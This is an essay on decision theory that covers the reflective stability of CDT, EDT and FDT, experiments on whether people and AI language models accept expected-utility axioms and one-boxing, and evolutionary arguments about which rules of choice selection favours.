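### Rewriting yourself at noon

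A decision theory is reflectively stable if agents who follow it would choose to keep it when able to redesign themselves. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows that causal decision theory (CDT) is not reflectively stable, using the example of an agent that is about to face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Once the copy exists, neither can affect what the other does, so if both follow CDT, both defect and each gets 1. Before the copying, however, an agent following CDT would choose to abandon it and rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause the copy to cooperate too and each would get 2.

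Agents who start with CDT might not all rewrite themselves into followers of something like FDT. Suppose a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at noon today, and it knows that it will play Newcomb's problem twice, with separate boxes and the usual prizes. One predictor scanned the agent yesterday, predicted how it would rewrite itself and what its successor would do, and has already filled the first opaque box or left it empty. Another predictor will scan the successor tomorrow and only then decide whether to fill the second. Each predictor is right 99% of the time.

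Whatever the agent writes at noon will affect tomorrow's scan. Writing a successor that takes only one box from tomorrow's predictor will probably cause the million to be there, so the agent writes that successor.

Yesterday's scan is over, so nothing the agent writes at noon can change what is in the opaque box. The agent therefore tells its successor to take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. The predictor probably foresaw this, so the successor will probably find the opaque box empty.

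According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor acts as if it controls the things logically correlated with its choices, but only those that its own creation causally affects. This limit depends on causal influence, not on dates, so the successor would also take both boxes from a predictor that acts tomorrow using a backup made yesterday.

The successor won't correct this later, because it judges every further change by the standard it received at noon, and by that standard nothing is wrong. According to Arbital, any agents it creates will treat the same moment as special. A million years later, its descendants would still take both boxes from a predictor that relied on the old scan.

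At noon, an agent that starts with standard EDT instead tells its successor to take one box from both predictors. It treats its own choice as evidence about yesterday's prediction, so writing a successor that takes one box is evidence that the box contains the money. An agent that starts with FDT does the same, because yesterday's predictor modelled the procedure that is now deciding what to write.

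We can separate EDT from FDT with a third predictor, who also scanned the agent yesterday but used a transparent box. Suppose the agent looked into it this morning and saw a million dollars. As in the earlier case with transparent boxes, an EDT agent will want to take both boxes and an FDT agent only one, and each will instruct its successor to do the same.

| Starting theory | Predictor who will scan tomorrow | Predictor who scanned yesterday, box closed | Predictor who scanned yesterday, million already seen |
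|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| EDT | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| FDT | One box | One box | One box |

If the EDT agent could have rewritten itself before it looked, it would have told its successor to take one box from the third predictor too, since that would have been evidence that it would find a million there. So EDT isn't reflectively stable either, and Soares and Fallenstein say it has much the same problem as CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem.

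### What depends on the starting point

All three agents agree about tomorrow's predictor, and about every other prediction that the new code can influence. They converge in behaviour but may still disagree about what is rational. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that you should bind yourself to take one box if you can do so before the prediction. But he argues that this would turn your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything, and that nobody can rationally decide to take one box.

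Disagreement about the old scan can be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has a copy of a wealthy trading program's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of payment. The program can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides. A program that would use this chance to bind itself to refuse would be safe, because he could work that out from the code. But a CDT program reasons that it can no longer affect the code he bases his forecast on. If the virus comes, paying will be $50 million cheaper than refusing, so it won't bind itself. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even spend $49 million to stop someone else from making the change.

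The difference between FDT and a successor to CDT may hardly matter in ordinary dealings, because most agents will never meet anyone who scanned them in detail before they could rewrite themselves. It could matter between civilisations too far apart to exchange a signal. If two such civilisations reason in similar ways, followers of FDT might take this into account and do what they would like their counterparts to do. A successor to CDT would ignore the similarity, because nothing it does can affect the other civilisation.

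Even two civilisations that both started with CDT could differ. Suppose one rewrote itself in year 100 and the other in year 200, and a predictor scanned both in year 150. If that predictor then gives them Newcomb's problem, the first will take one box and the second will take two. A rule whose recommendations depend on when it was adopted is a poor candidate for anything like a physical law.

How an agent would redesign itself also depends on whom it expects to meet. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but people who would have taken one box in the original problem get $1,000, while those who would have taken both get $1,001,000. An agent that expected to meet her more often than Newcomb's predictor would do well to become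 a two-boxer.

This isn't a fair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on what you would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, because in both cases someone rewards people for a disposition. A commenter on his post replied that demons like this are rare, but that people decide every day whether to trust someone by judging their character, which is close to Newcomb's problem. The commenter is probably right about human life, but then the case for becoming a one-boxer depends partly on what kind of agents you deal with, and a distant civilisation might deal with different kinds.

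### Hanson on what competition preserves

The economist Robin Hanson relies on competition rather than redesign. He told the podcaster David Wright, in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, that competition is one of the most robust things we can use to predict strange worlds. In his account, living things have gradually acquired tools that help them compete, such as senses, memory and ways of choosing what to do. Decision theory then provided a standard for those choices to approximate, under which an agent should have some idea of what it wants and how uncertain it is, and should combine these into a plan. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps agents that can also think about other agents' plans. After that came language, law and other institutions for working together. Hanson thinks humans invented some of the tools that "all agents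 in the future will want to have".

This is plausible, partly because it is a modest claim. Hanson speaks of "some degree" of decision theory, which followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all have, as does an agent that can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album. Competition could make these tools universal without settling any of the disputes between decision theorists.

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how this might happen. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know this about each other, none of them will go unless they expect the other nine to. If they all follow FDT, each sees that the others are reasoning in the same way, so they all vote. The CDT followers could get the same result by signing a contract that fines anyone who stays away $2,000, because each would then vote whatever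 she expected of the others. Competition between a society of CDT followers and a society of FDT followers would favour getting all ten people to the booth, which Hanson's institutions can do as well as a new decision theory can.

Hanson also told Wright that the space of possible minds "really is enormous", and that the differences between human groups are not a reliable guide to it. Our descendants may alter their minds at more fundamental levels than humans ever have, so they may lack some of our problems and have others we can't imagine. He added that people who try to prove things impossible have a poor record, and suggested looking at concrete proposals for how minds could differ from ours and at the software we already have.

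### Where the pressure is weak

The strength of competition varies widely. Hanson's rule of thumb is that you can predict what poor creatures will do just from what they must do to survive, but for rich creatures you need to know what they want. He compares colonists who spread out from Earth as fast as they can to cars in a race. The cars at the front must all have done whatever it takes to be there, while the losers could be doing almost anything. Behind the frontier, a settlement with a surplus could keep a wasteful decision procedure for a very long time.

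Exploiters may also be rare. Suppose a flaw costs a civilisation a thousandth of its wealth each time someone exploits it, and this happens once in a million years. The expected loss is a billionth of its wealth a year, so staying free of the flaw is worth no more than that. The losses that separate one decision theory from another usually require an even rarer kind of exploiter, one who can predict the agent.

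EDT has a weakness of this kind. Suppose you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out whether you would pay her $1,000 if she wrote to you. She sends a letter explaining all this only if there are no termites and you would pay, or if there are termites and you wouldn't. Once you have the letter, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, so under EDT you pay. But paying can't remove termites, and under both CDT and FDT you refuse. The essay *Can you control the past* adds that the predictor could do this every day, so a follower of EDT would receive many of these letters. This weakness would be a serious handicap in a galaxy full of such predictors, but harmless in one without them.

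Checking preferences for consistency also takes computation. An agent with a million options has about 500 billion pairs to compare, and it would be foolish to check them all to avoid a small loss. An insect does well with a few crude rules because a bigger brain would use more food than it helped the insect find. But storing one number per option takes far less memory than storing 500 billion separate preferences, and preferences based on those numbers can't form a cycle. So limits on computing power might also push agents towards utility functions, though probably rough ones, for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

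Finally, a single power might have no rivals. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination, which lets biologists predict so much from natural selection. A civilisation with one effective government could end much of that competition.

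Hanson described to Wright an imaginary case in which aliens had banned their own people from founding colonies. He thought we could infer things about aliens from their ability to enforce such a ban. For example, they would need to be good at planning and at keeping agreements, but they could be causal or evidential decision theorists. Similarly, *Coming Commitment Conflicts* predicts that the future will belong to creatures who directly value having more distant descendants, but only if competition, variation and selection continue for long enough.

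A ruler without rivals would face no competition, but it could still redesign itself. It would judge any redesign by the standards it already had, though, and the noon case shows that such standards can last a long time.

### What agreement would be evidence of

Suppose we found that many civilisations follow the same decision theory. They might have discovered it independently, copied it from one another, or kept it because it was useful. Their agreement is evidence that the theory is correct only to the extent that they would be more likely to agree if it were correct than if it were not.

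Suppose five civilisations each choose independently among three rival theories. If one theory is correct and careful thought tends to lead to it, each civilisation might have a two-thirds chance of accepting it and a one-sixth chance of accepting each of the others. If there is no fact about which is correct, each might be equally likely to accept any of the three. The chance that all five agree is then about 13% in the first case and 1.2% in the second, so their agreement would multiply the odds that there is a correct theory by about eleven.

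If four of five civilisations copied their decision theory from the fifth, all five would agree whether or not the laws of decision theory are like physical facts, so we would learn no more from all five than from one. Copying could be hard to rule out, because a decision theory is easier to send across space than an army, and Wright remarked that one culture can steal and adopt another's ideas without conquering anybody.

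Agreement that results from usefulness has a similar problem, since civilisations would adopt a useful theory whether or not it was correct. According to *Evolved Desires*, selection favours creatures with logarithmic preferences, for whom each doubling of their descendants matters equally. If every species we met had such preferences, we would have good evidence that these preferences help a lineage to last, but hardly any that everyone ought to have them. In a more extreme example from *Can you control the past*, a powerful being pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. It might be worth rewriting yourself to believe it, but Paris would still be in France. The essay allows that one could look instead for advantages that hold up across many situations. Those would tell us more about what works in general, though a two-boxer could still deny that working in general makes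 an act right.

That leaves independent discovery, and we have only small examples of it. Soares and Fallenstein report that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn separately reached the idea behind FDT of treating a choice as the output of an algorithm. This is some evidence of convergence, but both are humans who were working on the same family of puzzles. We have no cases from beyond Earth. *What can we say about the cosmic host* compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology because neither has had anything to experiment on.

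If the civilisations had all independently concluded that one should take one box, the significance of their agreement would also depend on what they believed before and what their neighbours rewarded. If they all began with EDT, their agreement might show only that they began alike. We would learn more if they had started with rival theories and never been in contact. We would learn more still if some of them lived among demons who paid two-boxers, and had been argued out of taking both boxes anyway. Usefulness couldn't explain why those civilisations changed their minds, although a mistake that thinking beings find natural still might.

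## How people and AI systems respond to the rules of decision theory

We can explain the independence axiom to people and see whether they accept it, which we can't do with a distant civilisation. If understanding a rule reliably led people to follow it, we would have some reason to expect the same of other intelligent beings. We can also ask AI systems about such rules, although they learned much of what they know from human writing.

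### Savage's second thoughts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* traces doubts about whether people maximise expected utility to the middle of the last century. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais gave his choice problems to Leonard Savage, whose axioms included one closely related to independence. Savage's choices violated it. He later thought the problem over, reversed a preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error", but Allais thought the original choices were not a mistake.

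The conflict is easier to see in a version with smaller prizes.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Second choice | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is equivalent to having a one in four chance of getting to make the first choice, and otherwise getting nothing. If you plan to take the sure $3,000, you have a 25% chance of $3,000, and if you plan to gamble, you have a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of $4,000. Under the independence axiom, adding the same 75% chance of nothing to both options shouldn't change which you prefer.

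No utilities fit both preferences, as with Allais's larger prizes. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference requires *u*($3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × *u*($4,000), and the second requires it to be smaller.

One response, as before, is to redescribe the outcomes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the common choices can satisfy independence if each outcome includes what the other options would have paid.

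### Gilboa's test

Savage's change of mind suggests a way to tell a mistake from an unusual preference. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a choice is irrational for a particular person if that person would want to change it after hearing the analysis explained. By this test, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, but someone who understands the same explanation and still wants the same two options is not being irrational.

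The test needs no outside judge of what is rational, and researchers can run it. Gilboa accepts its awkward consequence that a person who sticks to a choice only because they didn't understand the explanation counts as rational too. A person who gives in to a clever but bad argument would also count as having been irrational before. A normative realist could therefore treat the results as evidence about which rules are correct, but not as what makes them correct, and Frege would presumably have objected to settling the question by majority opinion.

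Mongin (2017) argues that Allais meant his puzzle to challenge the theory as a standard of rationality, though most economists came to treat it as evidence about how people behave. On Mongin's reading, Allais was asking whether the person is rational more than whether each choice is. If people who are sensible in other respects go on making these choices after careful thought, that is a reason to doubt the axiom.

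### What people do after hearing the arguments

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a test of this kind in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Twenty-nine people made Allais's choices, with no real money at stake. Each person then read an argument against the way they had chosen, whether they had obeyed the axiom or broken it. When they chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common response.

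Both arguments have some appeal. Savage argues that if a numbered ticket decides your prize, and most tickets pay the same whichever option you take, you should ignore those tickets. The two choices are then identical. Allais argues that a certain prize deserves more caution than a long shot, which is the usual reason for breaking the axiom.

Twenty-nine people are too few to settle much. When economists repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments, 41% broke the axiom before reading an argument and 41% afterwards. The arguments changed people's minds, but in both directions. At the start, the violations divided fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the reverse. By the end, 50 people chose in Allais's pattern and only 11 in the reverse. Reflection therefore reduced the choices that hardly anyone defends, but increased the ones that Allais had defended.

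In psychology, the understanding/acceptance principle holds that the better people understand a sound rule, the more often they follow it. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, tested it on several well-known reasoning problems. They checked whether people with more cognitive ability and a greater tendency to reflect gave the standard answers more often. They also showed people arguments on both sides and recorded which way their answers shifted. The principle explained some of the gaps between people's answers and the standard ones, but not all. For instance, it did poorly on some problems where the standard answer relies on background statistics with no obvious causal role.

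Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, argued that there was little evidence that anyone could successfully use the principle in reverse, choosing between rival norms by seeing which one able and reflective people favour. Such people have also often spent longer at school, so they may accept a rule because somebody taught it to them.

### Asking people which rules they want

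In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow before showing them the gambles. Coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For transitivity, participants could agree that if they chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for them. If they didn't agree, they would make that choice themselves. Participants could earn less by agreeing to a bad rule.

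To check whether participants would agree to anything an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck added a reversed version of each axiom. Under reversed transitivity, for example, a person who chose A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. Participants accepted the six real axioms about 85% of the time (83% each for transitivity and independence) and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

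The participants then faced 33 choices between lotteries, which the experimenters had picked to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Accepting an axiom didn't make people more likely to follow it. People who had accepted one broke it in 30% of cases, and people who had turned it down broke it in 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. In 47% of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they kept the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that people changed to fit the rule as mistakes they wanted to correct, much as Savage did.

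This is decent evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence is weaker for the independence axiom than the overall figures suggest. Three quarters of the people who had accepted the axiom broke it. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choices only 34% of the time and dropped the axiom 16% of the time. It is hard to tell why others kept the conflict. They may have lost interest, or they may have seen the axiom as a good rule with exceptions, a view the experiment gave them no way to express.

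A follow-up on independence raises a further doubt about why people accept the axiom. Among the 500 people Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited online, those who did worse on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to bring their choices into line with it. We might have expected the opposite if people accepted the axiom because they understood it. They call this analysis only suggestive, but perhaps less reflective people deferred more readily to a rule on a screen.

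### Why the experiments disagree

One reason is that the experimenters explained the axiom differently. Coloured circles make independence look like common sense because they don't show what you might have to give up. Slovic and Tversky's readers saw the axiom applied to a sum of money they could have had for certain. Slovic and Tversky also gave people a reason to break the axiom, which Nielsen and Rehbeck did not. Someone drawn to the sure $3,000 may not be able to explain why that preference is reasonable, and may change their mind once somebody else explains it.

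Pressure to agree with the experimenter could affect both designs. In Slovic and Tversky's, each person reads an argument against their own choice, so anyone eager to please will switch. This pressure can't easily explain why people keep breaking the axiom, since it pushes those who broke it at first to obey it. But it could cause a good deal of meaningless switching. In the repeat with 147 people, 53% of those who had broken the axiom switched to obeying it, while 36% of those who had obeyed it switched to Allais's pattern. If people had switched only to be agreeable, the two rates should have been about the same.

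Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed axioms detect people who say yes to everything. They wouldn't detect a student who could tell which rules an economist was likely to approve of, and a decoy like "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C" is fairly easy to spot. But nobody lectured these participants. They saw only that two of their own answers conflicted, and they could change either one to resolve the conflict.

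The experiments suggest that people readily accept independence when they see it stated as a general rule, but much less readily when they see what it forbids. Savage and Allais disagreed about whether to trust the general rule or the particular choice, so counting how many people favour each can't settle their dispute. A very intelligent species might be divided in the same way.

### Philosophers and Newcomb's problem

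Perhaps people need more than an hour in a laboratory to develop understanding. Philosophers who specialise in decision theory have spent years on Newcomb's problem, and the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 put it to them and many other philosophers. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the 2009 figures. The 2020 figures for all respondents come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, and those for specialists come from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post that breaks the answers down by field.

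| Group | Number | Accept or lean towards one box | Accept or lean towards two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, philosophy faculty | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| 2009, decision theory specialists | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% |
| 2020, all who answered the question | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| 2020, decision theory specialists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Among faculty who picked a side, the share who took two boxes hardly changed between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. It was about 60% in 2009. In comparable departments in 2020, 43% took two boxes and 28% took one, which again puts the two-boxers at about 60%. One-boxing appears to have become more popular in the overall figures, but the surveys count people differently. The 2020 figures leave out 714 people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough, while the 2009 figures include such people in the total. The 2020 survey also covered many more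 departments.

Specialists favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem more strongly than other philosophers do. They may have understood something that others miss. Among 217 philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 survey, one-boxers and two-boxers were about equally common, which would be consistent with people adopting causal decision theory as they learn more. But specialists' preference could also reflect who chooses to specialise, since someone who finds causal decision theory hopeless may not want a career among its defenders.

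Other communities prefer one-boxing. In a 2012 survey of readers of LessWrong, the rationalist community's main website, 726 people took one box and 78 took two. In a separate poll there, most respondents were at least 99% confident in one-boxing. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, whose writer would take one box, points out that nearly all the posts on the subject had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. A graduate seminar could influence its students in the same way. A large majority within either group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because its members learned the problem from one another.

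There could be a fact about how many boxes to take even though experts have long disagreed about it. People disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether atoms exist, and atoms existed throughout. But the disagreement is evidence against the idea that everyone who fully understands the arguments will accept the same answer. At least a fifth of the specialists in 2020 took one box, and it would be hard to argue that they had all misunderstood the case for taking two. If there is a fact here, either understanding the arguments isn't enough to find it, or nobody has yet found the arguments that would settle the question.

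### Whether AI preferences become more coherent

AI systems offer a different kind of test because they aren't human and we can ask them the same question thousands of times. The systems in these studies are large language models, programs that learn by predicting text and are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It is debatable whether they have preferences in the full sense, but they make choices that we can check for consistency.

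*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, asked AI models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for one utility function that would explain their choices. Its statistical model gives each outcome a fixed score, adds random noise to both scores for each choice, and selects the outcome with the higher total. The paper found that more capable AI models had more coherent preferences. This result attracted attention because the developers had not explicitly programmed a utility function into the models.

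Later work supports part of this. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models using questions from Quora and found that the chance of a preference cycle fell as general ability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models tended to pick the option in a particular position. Leaving out the worst of these weakened the correlation to −0.60 across 14 models, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. The paper counts position bias as incoherence because it also causes cycles. That is reasonable, but a model that always picks the first option seems to be ignoring the question rather than acting on circular preferences.

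Many models do well on simple tests of transitivity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored them on a scale where 1 means no cycles. Scores ranged from 0.957 for a small model, Qwen 3 8B, to 1.000 for OpenAI's leading models and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change your choice between the first two. This rule differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.

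Models appear less coherent under harder tests. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices isn't enough to show coherence, because coherent values should extend to new cases. It varied the details of the statements that models compared and found less coherence than *Utility Engineering* had reported. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Reasoning before answering appeared to matter more than size. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a similar result from Tak and colleagues, who tested models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, but much better compliance when the models did more reasoning.

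This resembles Savage's experience more than Allais's, since longer reasoning brought the models closer to the axioms. But a model that reasons at length may be repeating textbook advice, and the people who trained it may have rewarded such answers.

The way researchers ask also affects the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models several kinds of numerical question and found that no model's answers could all come from a single scale of value in dollars. The disagreements between a model's answers were often large relative to the price, and sometimes changed which offer came out ahead.

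Some of this might be noise, since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that explanation. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one fixed ranking plus random noise of the usual kind, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this pattern on a set of moral dilemmas, in ways that random sampling didn't explain. Several rankings predicted models' choices better than one. A model may therefore have several rankings rather than a single noisy one, and it could become more capable without those rankings coming to agree.

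A model's choices can also closely fit one utility function without showing that the model acts on those preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of religions, animals, countries and policies for seven models. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the paper reports that outcomes ranked highly in direct questions did not work as rewards in the way one would expect. If a preference is something that explains what an agent does, it is doubtful that such a model has coherent preferences, even though its answers are coherent.

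*Revealed Rationality* cites experiments in which researchers used Dutch books and money pumps to extract money from incoherent language models. A company that lost money this way would have a reason to train the incoherence out of its models. That would push models to avoid cyclic preferences, although, as with the egg and the wedding album, it need not force them to rank everything.

### What AI systems do in Newcomb's problem

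In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar problems, now known as DTBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of the questions test capability and have a correct answer, and random guessing scores 40%. Other questions ask for attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answer. Separating the two is useful because a model could be very good at working out what causal decision theory recommends and still give attitude answers that reject it.

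*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* summarises the main finding about attitudes, which is that models that scored better on the capability questions, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box. In 2025, jacktlab informally tested the leading models on Newcomb's problem with web search turned off, and all of them took one box (*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*). *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* repeated the test with models from early 2026 and added the smoking lesion case. The models took one box and chose to smoke, the combination that FDT recommends.

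*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory (FDT) in 100 out of 100 trials. If agreement among capable minds were reliable evidence, this would strongly support FDT. But human specialists lean strongly towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where FDT recommends taking only one, so either the specialists or the models would have to be a poor guide to where careful thought leads.

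A more ordinary explanation is that the models may have picked up the views of particular writers. A decision theory that most academic philosophers don't accept has an enthusiastic following on LessWrong, where the discussion is public, long and easy for developers to collect. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 also gave answers sympathetic to rivals to CDT, but mostly to theories popular on LessWrong, such as FDT, rather than to EDT. This fits the ordinary explanation more clearly than the idea that each model worked through Newcomb's problem for itself, since EDT is the simpler way to arrive at one box.

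Later training can also shift these views. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in situations resembling a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, then gave it the 130 attitude questions from DTBench. Without the model being given a better argument, twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. If a model's preferred theory changes with the rewards in training, that preference may be better evidence of how the model was trained than of which theory is correct.

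### Why shared training text matters

When two models from different companies agree, they may be no more independent than two students who used the same textbook. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing, which include the puzzles, the standard arguments and many people's answers. If a hundred models agree for this reason, their agreement would be little more evidence than one model's answer, as with the civilisations that copied their decision theory from a neighbour.

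More capable models may take one box more often because they are better at judging the arguments, or because they have absorbed more of what people have written about an obscure subject. The correlation between ability and one-boxing fits both explanations. For example, a weak model might take both boxes because it misunderstands the set-up, while a strong one might take one box because it recognises the puzzle and repeats an answer from its training data.

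This objection applies a little less to coherence in ordinary preferences. Few people have written down how they would rank hundreds of unrelated outcomes, so a model can't just copy a ranking. But most human writing comes from people whose preferences are fairly consistent, and developers usually want consistent answers. A model could learn consistency from either source without ever losing anything by being inconsistent.

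We could reduce the influence of the philosophical debate by training a model only on text from before 1969, when Nozick published Newcomb's problem, and then explaining the problem to it. If several such models took one box after different kinds of later training, their agreement would be more informative than any evidence we have now. They would still have been trained on thousands of years of human writing about promises, threats and reputations, so we could not infer from them how a mind with no knowledge of humans would choose.

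## What evolutionary facts imply for the rules of choice

Natural selection shaped everyone who has taken part in these experiments and everyone who wrote the text that AI models learn from. It presumably shaped the ancestors of the distant civilisation too. If selection reliably produces creatures that obey the axioms, we have some reason to expect the civilisation to obey them. It would then also have a reason to wonder whether it accepts the axioms only because doing so helped its ancestors reproduce.

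### Cooper's derivation of the axioms

William Cooper, of the University of California, Berkeley, tried to derive decision theory from biology. In *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (2009), he presents a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies conform to Leonard Savage's axioms. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly the whole population follows it, no rare alternative can spread.

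Suppose birds can nest in trees, where they always raise 2 chicks, or on the ground, where they raise 4 if the nest stays dry and none if it floods. If each ground nest has an independent 40% chance of flooding, ground nesters average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 chicks and gradually replace the tree nesters. The surviving birds choose as if they were maximising expected utility, with chicks as the utility. They obey the axioms because selection favours the site with the higher average. If one site averages more chicks than a second, and the second more than a third, then the first averages more than the third, so a stable strategy can't have cyclic preferences. And if two sites do equally well in a flood, which one has the higher average depends only on how they do when dry, much as Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom requires.

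Cooper went further and held, according to Miller (2009) in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, that evolutionary pressures explain our logical standards as well as our ability to reason, and that any other standards would be a disadvantage in the long run. His paper *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* proposes basing a more general theory of rationality on evolutionary theory, which would reduce the theory of rational choice to biology. Frege would have objected that the spread of a rule does not make it correct.

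The biology also has a problem. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an earlier version of Cooper's derivation assumes that one type has the most expected offspring in every environment. Robson thinks the conclusion is then essentially just the law of large numbers. In a big enough population, the type with the highest average wins because individual luck averages out, but this averaging doesn't happen if everyone has the same luck.

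### When everyone has the same luck

Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. Animals of a risky type leave 3 offspring each in a good year and an average of 0.5 in a bad one, while animals of a safe type average 1.5 every year. The parents die after reproducing.

| | Risky type | Safe type |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring in a good year | 3 | 1.5 |
| Offspring in a bad year | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Growth over five good and five bad years, if all animals share the same year | 7.6-fold | 57.7-fold |
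| Growth over ten years, if each animal's luck is independent | 269-fold | 57.7-fold |

If all the animals share the same weather, then over five good years and five bad ones the risky type multiplies by 3⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 7.6. The safe type multiplies by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, and takes over. But if each animal has its own good or bad luck, about half the risky animals do well every year. The risky type then averages 1.75 offspring a year and outgrows the safe type.

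The expected number of risky animals after ten years is the same whether or not the animals share their luck. When they do share it, much of that average comes from rare runs of good years. The risky type will then be ahead after ten years only if at least seven of them were good, which has a probability of about 17%. After a hundred years, its chance of being ahead is about 1%. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) gives the general rule. With independent risks, a type's long-run growth rate is the logarithm of its average number of offspring. With shared risks, it is the average of the logarithm of the number of offspring, which is lower whenever the number varies.

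This breaks an assumption that von Neumann and Morgenstern made before stating any axioms, that a gamble's value to an agent depends only on the agent's possible outcomes and their probabilities. A risky animal faces an even chance of a good or a bad year whether or not it shares its luck with the others. Yet selection favours taking this gamble over a sure 1.5 offspring when luck is independent, and refusing it when luck is shared. Expected utility can explain either choice on its own, if utility is the number of offspring in the first case and the logarithm of that number in the second. But no single utility function over an animal's own offspring fits both.

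Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that selection can even favour a choice that looks plainly irrational. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, retells one of Robson's examples, a choice between two gambles. In the first, a single coin toss determines whether every animal in the population leaves 9 offspring or every animal leaves 1. In the second, a separate toss for each animal determines whether it leaves 8.5 or 1. Any individual should prefer the first gamble, which offers 9 instead of 8.5 at the same odds. But over one good year and one bad one, a population that takes the first gamble multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9, while a population that takes the second multiplies by 4.75 × 4.75, or about 22.6, so selection favours the second. This violates the independence axiom, which requires an animal that prefers 9 offspring to 8.5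 to also prefer a gamble with even odds of 9 or 1 to a gamble with even odds of 8.5 or 1.

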